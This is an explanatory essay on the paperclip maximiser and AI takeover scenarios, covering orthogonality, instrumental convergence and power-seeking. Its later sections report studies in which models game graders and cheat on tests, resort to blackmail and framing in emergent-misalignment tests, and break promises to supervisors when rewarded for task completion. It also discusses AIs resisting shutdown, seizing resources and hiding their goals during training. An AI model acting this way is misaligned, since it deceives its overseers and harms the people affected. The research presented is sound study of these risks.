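# The paperclip maximiser and other AI takeovers that would destroy what humans value

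## What the paperclip maximiser is and where it came from

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined artificial intelligence (AI) whose only aim is to maximise the number of paperclips, and which is capable enough to turn the planet into them. The idea dates from 2003. Philosophers and AI researchers use it to illustrate a wider range of futures in which AI systems take permanent control of the world and devote its resources to something people would find worthless.

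Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, described the idea in two short passages of *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003). In the paper, he asks how AI far more capable than any human would differ from ordinary technology, and what goals its builders should give it. One difference he lists is that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives, and he gives two examples. One machine exists to serve humanity, or some particular person, and has no wish to rebel. The other wants something "completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as it can, and would "resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal". Bostrom was arguing against the habit of reading human psychology into machines. That habit leads people to expect that a robot servant will resent its servitude and that a brilliant mind will outgrow a silly ambition, but in his view neither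 follows from intelligence alone.

A few pages later, while discussing whether to hurry or delay such machines, Bostrom uses the example again to describe an accident. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a serious error in designing an AI's goals and produces one whose top goal is making paperclips. It then converts "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. He adds that builders might also fail to make a benevolent machine by creating one that serves only themselves, or one that brings about a "false utopia", a world that looks attractive now but has permanently lost something essential to human flourishing. He argues that the machine's initial goal matters a great deal because nobody may be able to stop it afterwards.

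Bostrom argues that the machine would not correct the error itself either. He reasons that a person who cares about you will not try to become someone who wants to hurt you, because they judge the change by what they care about now. In the same way, a friendly AI would stay friendly, and a paperclip maximiser would keep its goal of making paperclips. He restricts the argument to machines with a definite top goal. It need not hold for humans, who have competing drives and may have no top goal at all.

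Bostrom calls his treatment a "cartoonish sketch". He concludes that building a superintelligent machine with great care and as soon as possible would minimise overall risk, because the machine could protect people from other dangers, such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

### Who thought of it first

The example appeared in writing before Bostrom's paper. On 11 March 2003 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used it in a message to the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change. He wrote that the hostile AIs that worried him would be pure computational intelligence "devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this seems stupid to us only because we bring our whole moral outlook to it. He did not introduce the example. Bostrom presented his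 paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that ran from 28 July to 2 August that year, and had it on his website by 5 August.

Yudkowsky therefore comes first in the public record by almost five months, but this does not establish who had the idea. Academics usually submit conference papers months ahead, so Bostrom may have written his passages before March. The two men also knew each other's work, and Bostrom cites two of Yudkowsky's texts in the paper, though he credits nobody for the paperclips. MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018) reproduces in full a podcast interview in which the neuroscientist Sam Harris asked about the origin. Yudkowsky answered "As far as I know, it's me" and then allowed that it could still be Bostrom. In 2023 Yudkowsky offered $200 to anyone who could find an earlier message of his on the subject, and nobody has publicly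 produced one.

LessWrong, the forum about rationality and AI most closely associated with the idea, has changed its account of where the idea came from. Its older encyclopedia entry, *Paperclip maximizer*, credits Bostrom with the first description, while the entry that replaced it, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, credits Yudkowsky with the first mention. The present evidence doesn't show who was first. The two may have come up with the idea independently, or one may have heard it from the other in a private conversation, since the dates fit both explanations.

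The question matters more because Bostrom and Yudkowsky meant different things. Bostrom's programmers specify the wrong goal, whereas Yudkowsky says he had in mind a goal that nobody chose and that happens to favour tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. Popular retellings mostly follow Bostrom, who gave the story its familiar form in *Superintelligence* (2014). There, an AI that manages a factory is given the goal of maximising paperclip production, and it converts the Earth and then large parts of the observable universe into paperclips. The journalist Angela Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, presented the thought experiment as Bostrom's creation, and most later readers met it that way. In the 2017 computer game *Universal Paperclips*, which Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* reviewed, the player starts by clicking a button to make single paperclips and ends by converting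 the universe into them.

A similar and probably older story comes from Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He once suggested that a program built to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers. Unlike the paperclip maximiser, Minsky's program at least pursues something that people want.

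### Basic terms

A superintelligence, in the sense Bostrom gives the word, is an intellect that far outperforms the best humans in practically every field, social skills and general wisdom included. A system that could outdo the best biologists at biology and the best diplomats at negotiation, and so on through nearly every other human pursuit, would be one. Deep Blue, the chess computer, was not, since it could only play chess. Bostrom also excludes the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but is too loosely joined to count as a single intellect. (You cannot hold a conversation with it.)

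A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, as a music lover wants to hear a favourite song. An instrumental goal is something the agent wants only because it helps achieve a final goal, as the same person wants money for a concert ticket. For the paperclip maximiser, paperclips are the final goal, while steel and electricity are instrumental goals.

People easily confuse wanting paperclips as a means with wanting them as an end. In February 2004 Keith Henson, a contributor to the SL4 mailing list, where Yudkowsky and others discussed advanced AI, suggested that a paperclip machine might start to think about what paperclips are for. It could then switch from metal to plastic, move on to report covers, which do the job better, or give up on fastening paper altogether. Yudkowsky (2004) replied by asking why any of that would matter to a mind that only wants paperclips. Henson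 had treated the clips as a means of holding paper together, as they are for us, but the maximiser wants the clips themselves and has no interest in paper.

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a score, which the agent tries to make as high as it can. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, a more recent LessWrong entry, supplies one for this case: count the paperclips, and multiply by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. A thousand clips that last a hundred seconds each would score 100,000. Because the agent cannot be certain what its actions will lead to, it compares them by expected score:

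expected score of an action = sum over all outcomes of (probability of the outcome, given the action) × (score of the outcome)

Suppose one action guarantees 100,000 points, and a gamble offers a one-in-ten chance of 2,000,000 points and otherwise nothing. The gamble has an expected score of 200,000, so the maximiser takes it. The formula has no term for human lives, so they affect its choice only through their effect on the number of clips. Yudkowsky notes that the idea still holds if the agent's powers of calculation are limited, provided that it always prefers, among the actions it has evaluated, the one it expects to yield the most paperclips.

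A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers did not intend and would reject. For example, a hospital AI would be misaligned if its developers wanted it to cure patients but it aimed to have as many patients as possible marked "cured" in their files. Falsifying the files might be easier for it than curing the patients.

### Takeover, extinction and the loss of value

Writers in this field call the worst outcomes existential catastrophes. Bostrom (2009) defines an "existential disaster" as an event that either causes the extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. This definition does not mention humans, and a paperclip maximiser would be intelligent and come from Earth, so one could argue that Earth-originating intelligence would survive even if the maximiser won and every human died. The maximiser's victory would still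 be an existential catastrophe, because paperclips would replace everything that intelligence might have achieved.

In the usual story, the AI takes control, all humans die, and everything valuable disappears. The story is a poor guide to the possibilities because any of these events could happen without the other two.

Misaligned AIs might seize all political and military power and refuse to give it back, but leave people alone to raise families and write music. Humanity would lose its say over the future, which many people would consider a grave loss, but people would survive and much of what they care about would remain.

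Humans could go extinct without an AI takeover, and the future could still contain things of value. An asteroid could kill every person on Earth while other animals survived, and tens of millions of years later the descendants of some of those animals might build a civilisation with its own friendships and sciences.

Everything valuable could also be lost while humans survived and stayed in charge. For example, a line of human dictators could alter their subjects, and eventually themselves, until nobody could feel or care about anything, and make that permanent. Billions of people might still be alive. Bostrom's false utopia is a milder case, in which people lose some essential part of a good life without noticing at first.

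Each of these events therefore needs its own argument. Even if AIs would probably seize power, it doesn't follow that they would kill anyone, and the future might not be worth much even if they spared a few million people.

### Common misreadings

Critics sometimes object that nobody would build a paperclip maximiser, and the people who tell the story agree. In the MIRI interview, Yudkowsky says that researchers at the leading laboratories are not foolish enough to tell an AI to make paperclips, and he compares the idea to a film plot that needs somebody to be stupid. He worries instead that it is technically difficult to give an AI a particular goal and have it keep that goal, so it may end up with a different one. In Bostrom's version, well-meaning programmers do make a mistake, but he has said that he does not expect the scenario to happen literally. According to LessWrong, paperclips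 were chosen because people are unlikely to build an AI around them and because they carry little of the emotional charge of curing cancer or winning wars, which makes the example clear but also easy to mock.

The AI in the story does not hate anyone. In a debate published by the economics website Econlib (2016), Yudkowsky described the danger as an opportunity cost, which is what one gives up by using a resource one way rather than another. Human bodies are made of atoms that could be turned into paperclips, so leaving people alive means making fewer paperclips. Similarly, a farmer who ploughs a meadow may kill the mice living there without bearing them any ill will. An AI's lack of malice is therefore not reassuring by itself.

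The charge of stupidity is harder to answer, because it seems that a mind able to outwit everybody on Earth should notice that paperclips are pointless. LessWrong concedes that the behaviour would be stupid in a human, who would be failing at things humans want, such as life, love and variety. The maximiser doesn't want these things, so it isn't failing in this way. In the MIRI interview, Yudkowsky supports this by imagining that a being from another dimension offers our civilisation a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip we make. We would get very good at making them, and we would keep growing food and doing research, because starving or ignorant people make fewer paperclips. Nobody would call the effort unintelligent. He argues that an AI that wanted paperclips for their own sake could plan just as well.

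The bargain shows that making paperclips on a vast scale can take a great deal of intelligence. But the people in Yudkowsky's example have ordinary human motives and treat paperclips as a means of payment. Perhaps a mind that cared only about paperclips could never become so capable. Yudkowsky answers that such a mind would need to keep asking only two factual questions: how many paperclips a given plan would produce, and which plan would produce a very large number. Neither question requires an opinion about whether paperclips are worth having. He grants that some minds, including human ones, change what they want as they grow smarter, but he denies that every possible mind must.

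Harris raised the contrary view of the physicist David Deutsch, who regards future AIs as something like our descendants, with values continuous with ours. In Harris's summary, Deutsch thinks any AI we build will by definition be an extension of us. Yudkowsky replied in the MIRI interview that definitions cannot determine what a machine will do once somebody switches it on. If an unkind AI were enclosing the sun in solar collectors, declaring that it was never truly intelligent would not stop it.

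## How an AI could end up with a worthless goal

In his reply to Deutsch, Yudkowsky assumes that a mind could be brilliant and still want something pointless. Bostrom named this claim the orthogonality thesis in 2012. In *Superintelligence*, he says roughly that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The word comes from geometry, where orthogonal lines meet at right angles, so you can move along one without getting any further along the other.

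The weak form of the thesis is only that a superintelligence that wants paperclips could exist. Yudkowsky also defends a strong form, that such a mind would be no harder to build than one with a sensible goal, apart from any difficulty in the goal itself. Neither form is about likelihood, though readers often take the thesis to mean that a very intelligent mind is about equally likely to have any goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the philosopher Stuart Armstrong for inviting this reading in his defence of the thesis, although he probably meant only that few combinations of intelligence and goal are impossible. Equal likelihood is hard to believe because, as the AI researcher Richard Ngo points out, superintelligences would then be as likely as humans to have goals about souls, or about phlogiston, the substance that early chemists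 thought burning released.

The argument for the weak form is that planning and wanting are separate jobs. A chess program has one part that works out which positions could follow from a move and another that scores those positions. If a programmer reverses the scores, the program searches as well as before but now picks moves that help it lose. Armstrong challenges anyone who denies the thesis to explain why people who sincerely wanted paperclips, and who knew how to build a superintelligence, could not build one that shared their aim.

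The "more or less" allows for exceptions. A mind that wanted above all to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long, and a very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal. The chess program also has its goal written in one place where it can easily be changed, while a language model such as ChatGPT has no such place. The argument is therefore a good reason to think a paperclip maximiser could exist, but it gives almost no information about whether anyone's methods for building AI would produce one.

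### Would a superintelligence think better of it?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two different senses. People who expect a superintelligence to escape human control mean general intelligence, which is all the mental abilities humans have, to a higher degree, while people who defend the orthogonality thesis mean what Müller and Cannon call instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goal one has. General intelligence includes the ability to reason about ethics and to reflect on one's goals, so a machine that had it might stop pursuing its goal after concluding that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong.

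Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligent AI whose goal is to win at the board game Go. Writers on AI risk readily imagine it working out that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances, but never that killing all humans is bad or that one should keep promises. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary and conclude that the standard argument is unsound, although they accept that a merely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

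The mathematician Olle Häggström answered Müller and Cannon within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He grants that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals but argues, as Bostrom did, that it would judge any new goal by the one it already has. A paperclip maximiser that considered preserving ecosystems instead would nearly always find that keeping its current goal leads to more paperclips.

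Häggström describes a case in which the maximiser would change its own goal. A more powerful AI captures it and threatens to destroy every paperclip it can find unless the maximiser rewrites that goal. If the maximiser agrees, the captor will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, as big as Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The maximiser agrees because it expects this to leave more paperclips than refusing would.

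Häggström replies that the Go player could consider the thought that killing is bad as easily as we can, but might not accept it, because intelligent minds are also good at rejecting falsehoods. If "bad" means "leads to fewer Go wins", then the claim that killing is bad in itself is false, and a clever machine would see that. If "bad" means something else, such as "breaks the Ten Commandments", the machine could agree that killing is bad but have no reason to care.

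This leaves one way to avoid the danger, which Häggström calls the Moral Realism Tall Order. It requires that an objectively true morality exists, that any sufficiently intelligent mind can discover it, and that discovering it would compel that mind to act on it. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. Häggström doubts that all three hold, but he gives the possibility some probability and lowers his estimate of the danger accordingly. He also admits that his reasoning is slightly circular, because he assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal. Even a true morality might not save us. If it required maximising pleasure, a superintelligence that obeyed it might replace human brains with matter arranged to feel pleasure more efficiently.

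Häggström has the stronger case on whether the argument uses "intelligence" ambiguously. An AI that takes over the world needs to be good at planning, engineering and persuasion, which are all instrumental skills, so one sense of the word is enough for the whole argument. He is less convincing about humans. He attributes our habit of revising our aims to confusion about what we want, but humans are the only general intelligences we know, and their example could equally suggest that such minds don't come with fixed final goals. Whether an AI has fixed final goals depends on how people build it.

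### Asking for the wrong thing

People might give an AI a bad goal by poorly defining what they want. Bostrom calls it "perverse instantiation" when an AI satisfies a goal as its designers defined it, but by means that violate what they intended. In his best-known example, the designers ask a superintelligence to make people smile, and it paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. If they forbid it to touch the muscles, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask it to make people happy instead, it can put electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres. In an example from LessWrong, an AI with the goal of eliminating cancer vaporises every human being.

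An AI able to do these things would know what its designers meant, but it would still pursue the definition they wrote down, because that is its goal. *Why ASI alignment is hard*, a LessWrong overview, compares it to an overly literal genie that does what people say instead of what they mean. The AI could use its knowledge of what the designers really wanted to predict when they will object.

Nobody writes a final goal into a modern language model. Developers first train the model to predict text, then apply reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's answers and training adjusts the model towards higher scores. But somebody still has to decide what earns a high score, and can get it wrong. In 2016 OpenAI published a video of an AI playing a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The AI learned to drive in circles through the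 same few targets because this earned more points than finishing the race.

### Learning the wrong thing

An AI could also acquire a bad goal even if its designers reward the right thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a famous example in which researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The AI learned to run to the right, which earned the full reward as long as the coin stayed there. Because "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behaviour throughout training, the reward could not favour one goal over the other.

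Researchers call it an outer alignment failure when an AI is given a badly chosen goal, and an inner alignment failure when the goal is well chosen but the AI fails to learn it. Bostrom's paperclip story describes an outer failure. The version Yudkowsky says he meant describes an inner one, in which a system's internal processes settle on an arbitrary goal as it grows more capable. John David Pressman, a writer on AI who discussed the idea at length in 2025, does not believe that Yudkowsky originally meant this. Yudkowsky's March 2003 message is consistent with either account.

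Yudkowsky's favourite precedent is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, but it produced humans who want sweet food and sex, and who invented artificial sweeteners and contraception once they were clever enough. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI generalises from similar considerations to argue that superintelligence is "very likely" to pursue the wrong goals. Human evolution shows that a powerful selection process can miss its target. But it is a single case, and developers, unlike evolution, can inspect a partly trained model and correct it.

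The smile maximiser could arise by either route. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training machines to recognise happiness in human faces and voices, and then making that happiness their aim. Yudkowsky objected in 2008 that every photograph of a smiling person shows both "a happy human" and "a thing shaped like a smile", so a machine could learn either description. A machine that learned the second might fill the galaxy with smiling faces the size of molecules. The photographs would not have ruled this out, because none of them would show a smile that small.

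### Why the worthless thing might be tiny

The faces in that example are tiny for a reason that applies to many goals. Suppose an AI scores one point for each object of a certain kind. From a fixed amount of matter, it can make

number of objects = total mass ÷ mass of one object

If the objects weigh one gram each, a kilogram of metal yields 1,000 points. If the AI can shrink them to 10^-20 grams, the mass of about a hundred iron atoms, the same kilogram yields 10^23 points. The Earth weighs about 6 × 10^27 grams, so turning the whole planet into one-gram paperclips would score 6 × 10^27 points, which the smaller design could match with sixty tonnes of metal. An AI that cares only about the count will therefore make the smallest objects that still count.

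LessWrong now calls such an AI a squiggle maximiser, partly because "paperclip" makes people think of stationery. An AI that scored a point per paperclip could make more of them from the same material by making each one smaller. Other scoring rules would remove or limit this incentive. An AI that scored a point per gram of paperclip would gain nothing from shrinking them, and one that counted only clips able to hold ten sheets of paper would soon reach a minimum size. Yudkowsky compares this saving of resources to human thrift, since we buy cookies that cost a dollar rather than a hundred thousand dollars so that we have resources left for other fun.

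This explains why a goal of counting things would favour small things, but not why an AI would have such a goal. In July 2024 Ngo offered an explanation on LessWrong, which he presented as his reconstruction of Yudkowsky's view and did not endorse. He starts from the idea that intelligent minds compress what they know. Someone who understands gravity, for example, can remember one law instead of a long table of how objects fall. The more intelligent a mind becomes, the more compressed its picture of the world should be. Ngo assumes that the same pressure acts on goals, because he sees no clear division between how a mind represents its beliefs and how it represents its desires.

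He then argues that a goal is simpler to represent if the mind can score each small region of space separately and add up the results. This works for squiggles but not for freedom or justice, which can't be measured in a cube a few atoms wide. A goal is also simpler without detailed limits. "As many squiggles as possible in this room" requires a definition of a room that settles whether doorways and half-built walls count, so it is more complex than "as many as possible anywhere I can reach". The simplest goals therefore look like filling the universe with some small pattern.

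Ngo argues that training might not stop this drift. A model that made squiggles would score badly, but one that understood its situation might behave well during training to protect its real goal. Its behaviour would then hardly depend on that goal, so the pressure towards simplicity could keep changing the goal without any visible sign. He cites hedonic utilitarians, who think that only pleasure matters, as a human parallel. By searching for simple principles, a few of them have arrived at the idea of filling the universe with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

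Readers of the post disputed the step from compressed knowledge to simple goals. One compared a paramecium, a dog and a human, and observed that more intelligent creatures seem to have more complicated goals. A smarter mind may store each idea more efficiently, but it also has many more ideas to store. Others pointed out that good compression preserves what matters about the original. A mind that discarded most of its goal to save space would be making a mistake by its own standards, and a superintelligence would have plenty of storage. These objections seem right to me about ordinary learning, and Ngo's utilitarians are a rare exception among philosophers.

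Yudkowsky considers the squiggles' small size a side issue. He wrote in the comments that they could just as well be giant mechanical clocks, and that what matters is that they would be worthless even to someone with very broad sympathies. When Ngo asked how likely a misaligned superintelligence was to mainly value tiny squiggles, Yudkowsky said he had never considered the question. He guessed odds of 1 to 3, a 25% chance, but thought the odds might be off by a factor of 10 or 100 in either direction. A factor of 100 on the odds gives a range of probabilities from about 0.3% to 97%. He added that he would not be shocked if AI goals turned out far more complicated than human ones.

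### Do human concepts bring human goals?

Yudkowsky formed these views before anyone had trained a capable AI on human writing. Pressman argues that the systems built since are much less alien than Yudkowsky expected. Networks that different teams train on different data, even different kinds of data, come to represent the world in similar ways. Researchers can now translate between the internal representations of two text models without any matching examples, which would be impossible if each model represented the world in its own way.

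Pressman also cites work on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network. Noise that no human would notice can make a network mistake an apple for a dog, and people used to take this as proof that networks do not recognise apples the way humans do. Newer training methods reduce the problem without solving it. To make a network trained this way misread a handwritten digit, a researcher has to alter the digit until it starts to look like a different number to humans too.

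If a model already has a good concept of a happy person, training can attach a goal to that concept instead of to "a thing shaped like a smile". This makes the molecular smile less likely. But two minds can share a concept and want different things. For example, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer both understand what guilt is but seek opposite verdicts. Pressman agrees that networks learn similar pictures of the world but differ in what they do with them. He therefore thinks the paperclip maximiser remains possible, though he doubts that the first AIs to match humans in all areas will be anything like it.

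### Accidental goals in real models

Training recently gave OpenAI's models a pointless habit by accident. Starting with GPT-5.1, they began to put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which unintentionally gave high rewards to metaphors about such creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times the rate elsewhere, and a feedback loop in training also spread the habit to other personalities. This was only a habit of style, whereas a model with goblins as a goal would choose whatever actions led to more of them.

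Other accidents affect how a model behaves towards people. In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many unrelated situations. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) produced this effect in Meta's language model Llama-3.3-70B. They gave the model 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and included hints about how to cheat. The model could end the program before the tests ran or write the expected answers directly into its code. In the training runs where it learned to cheat, it cheated almost every time by the end.

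Jose and Stastny then put the model in situations unrelated to programming tests. In one, it worked as an assistant at a trading firm that would expand its AI programme if one more human manager broke the rules, and the model had the chance to frame somebody. In another, it could use blackmail to stop the firm from installing a system that would detect misaligned AI. Models that had learned to cheat scored clearly worse across these and other tests, while models that had not showed no such change. When the researchers added a short instruction during training that cheating was acceptable in this case, the model cheated as before, but afterwards it scored about as well as models that had never cheated.

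The researchers also tried to teach the model in advance that cheating was acceptable, using about 56,000 invented documents. The model came to speak well of cheating, even under hostile questioning, but it ended up more misaligned than it did without the documents. Its combined misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs with the documents, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without them. A model's stated views can therefore be a poor guide to how further training will change it.

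These results come from one model and one set of problems, and the wider evidence is mixed. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o that had learned to cheat, and both scored 0% on its main measure of misalignment. However, an internal feature that the researchers associate with a "toxic persona" was more active in GPT-4o. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven from one question to the next.

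Emergent misalignment is fairly different from what Yudkowsky predicted. Training did instil something nobody chose, but the results were blackmail and false accusations, which are familiar kinds of human wrongdoing. Jose and Stastny suspect that the model had already learned from human text to associate cheating with bad character. If so, its human concepts shaped what went wrong, as one would expect from Pressman's argument.

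Reward-seeking comes closer to the squiggle story. A reward-seeking model does what it believes its grader will reward, regardless of what its users or developers want. This is difficult to detect, because a helpful model and a reward-seeking one behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Any difference in behaviour between the copies then shows whether the model follows the grader or OpenAI's leadership.

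They applied this to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a capability-focused training run with no safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds it cannot finish the task without it. A late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

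In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that other researchers had trained to cheat. On a harmless matter of programming style, it shifted an average of 86 points towards the grader's preference, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. A cheating version of another model, Kimi K2.5, shifted far less.

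Nobody at OpenAI intended to make o3 care about its grader, and Yudkowsky has described squiggles as the possible end point of a goal that began as concern with a reward counter. But the snapshots lacked the safety training that a released model gets, and their reward-seeking varied from task to task. The method also cannot show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, so it cannot identify a final goal. A paperclip maximiser would pursue one aim without limit in every setting, even after its graders were gone. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that seeks approval has no defined target once there is no grader, and their experiments do not show what it would pursue then.

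## Why a harmless-sounding goal would lead to seizing resources

Some of an AI's behaviour may be predictable even if nobody knows its final goal, because agents with very different final goals often need the same things. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares them to drivers who are going to different places but nearly all have to stop for fuel.

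In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm unless people design them carefully. He presented the paper at a conference in March 2008. It lists several "drives", meaning tendencies that an AI will have unless something counteracts them, including self-preservation and acquiring resources.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that certain instrumental goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. Most people file a tax return because trouble with the authorities would disrupt their other plans, not because they feel an urge to file.

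### What a paperclip maker needs

Suppose a paperclip maximiser runs a factory that makes 10,000 clips an hour. If its owners switch it off tonight, it loses tomorrow's 240,000 clips and all the later ones. The maximiser doesn't value survival in itself, but it has a reason to survive as long as its goal extends into the future. It need not care which computer it runs on, because a copy elsewhere would make just as many clips. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes a case in which an AI might destroy itself to get out of the way of a stronger AI with the same goal.

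The maximiser would also protect its goal, for the reason Bostrom gave in 2003, and this could help make a takeover permanent. Bostrom considers protecting goals more basic than survival for software that can copy itself. He allows exceptions, such as an agent that adopts keeping its promises as a final goal and lets others verify this so that they will make deals with it. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals at all.

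A more intelligent maximiser would design better factories, so it has a reason to improve itself, but only when doing so would lead to more paperclips. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. An AI with reliable expert advisers might likewise not need more intelligence of its own. But an AI that could become the first superintelligence would gain enormously from improving itself, because it could then decide what happens to everything within reach.

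A paperclip maximiser would also have reason to keep acquiring steel, since at one gram per clip, every extra tonne yields another million clips. Bostrom argues that it is unwarranted to expect a superintelligence to stop seeking resources, even though people often lose interest in wealth once they have enough for comfort and status, and a superintelligence might have no peers to compete with for status. Advanced technology could turn almost any matter and energy to almost any purpose, and would also make them easy to collect. A single spacecraft able to build copies of itself could start the settlement of a large part of the observable universe. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter for defences, or for computers that worked out how to run the planet better.

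A paperclip maximiser need not look hostile at first. While it is weak, it might get the most clips by obeying its owners and buying its steel. Bostrom warns that this cooperation would end as soon as the AI expected to get more clips by destroying humanity than by working with people.

### Putting limits on the goal

Nobody needs unlimited paperclips, so the designers might ask for exactly one million. The AI scores 1 if there are exactly a million and 0 otherwise. Once it has made a million from a tonne of wire, making another would lower its score to 0, so it has no reason to turn the Earth into paperclips.

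It still maximises its expected score, though, which is now the probability that the count is right. Suppose it is 99.9999% sure. Counting again might make it a little surer, while stopping would gain it nothing. If checking doesn't lower its score, it counts again, then tests its scales, then builds better sensors in case its memory is faulty. Bostrom makes this point about an AI told to make 32 paperclips. Each test adds less certainty than the one before, but the AI keeps testing and acquiring resources for more tests unless some other action has a higher expected score. If the clips also have to last, it has a reason to protect them from rust and from people who might use them. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of one chapter of Bostrom's book, uses the term "infrastructure profusion" for the general problem of an AI putting most resources into infrastructure for its goal, to our detriment.

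At 99.9999% certainty, however, all the matter in the universe could add at most a millionth of a point to this AI's score, whereas the unlimited maximiser gains a million points from every tonne of steel. A small penalty would therefore stop it. If the designers subtracted a hundred-thousandth of a point for each tonne of material used, no check that needed more than 100 kilograms would be worth making. They would have to define "used" carefully, or the AI might avoid the penalty by persuading somebody else to build its sensors.

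A time limit removes different reasons for seizing resources. Suppose the AI has one week, ending at midnight on Friday, to make as many clips as possible, and later clips count for nothing. After the deadline, it has no reason to resist being switched off. It also has no reason to send out spacecraft, since even light could not reach the nearest star beyond the Sun in a week, or to build a factory that takes a month to finish. Until the deadline, though, it still has reason to get all the steel it can and to prevent anyone from interrupting. The deadline would be a real protection against an AI about as capable as a good factory manager. But a superintelligence might do a great deal in a week, and it would have no reason to save any resources for later.

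The two limits work better together. If the AI must have exactly a million clips on Friday, nothing it does on Saturday can change whether it succeeded, so the endless checking stops too.

Bostrom shows that making the AI impatient need not stop it from expanding. Its designers could make each clip worth half as much for every year of delay. The resources that a spacecraft could collect a hundred million years from now would then be worth almost nothing today, but so would the resources needed to launch it at that time. The discount shrinks both equally, so a launch that is worthwhile without the discount can stay worthwhile with it.

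The designers could also tell the AI to accept the first plan it finds that has at least a 95% chance of producing a million clips. Ordering a tonne of paperclips from a supplier would qualify, and the AI would then have no reason to recount them. But seizing the steel industry would also qualify, and the AI would choose whichever plan it happened to consider first.

The designers can repair this by telling the AI to choose, among the plans that pass, the one that uses the fewest resources. LessWrong Wiki lists minimising resource use among the unusual goals that would limit an AI's growth. This version comes closest to removing the incentive to seize resources, provided that the target is easy to reach. If people kept melting the clips down, or the designers demanded a 99.9999999% chance of success, even the passing plan that used the fewest resources might involve controlling everyone who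 could interfere.

So well-defined limits can remove most of the reason to seize resources. But the designers also have to give the AI the limited goal, and training can produce a different goal from the one they intended, as the coin-collecting example showed.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Bostrom's argument is informal, and critics have suspected him of attributing human ambition to machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) replied with a mathematical analysis of what would best serve most possible goals, rather than any particular one.

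They work with Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a finite number of states. At each step the agent takes an action, which moves it to another state or leaves it where it is, and every state has a reward. An optimal agent chooses its actions by the rule that brings it the most reward.

Consider an AI with two options. It can let somebody shut it down, which puts it in a single state that it can never leave. Or it can stay on and choose one of three rooms to remain in forever. It cares only about its average reward over an endless future, so only the place where it ends up matters. Now draw a reward for each of the four end states at random, independently and from the same continuous range. Each state is equally likely to get the highest reward, and three of the four are rooms:

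share of goals that favour staying on = 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 3/4

With 99 rooms, the share would be 99%.

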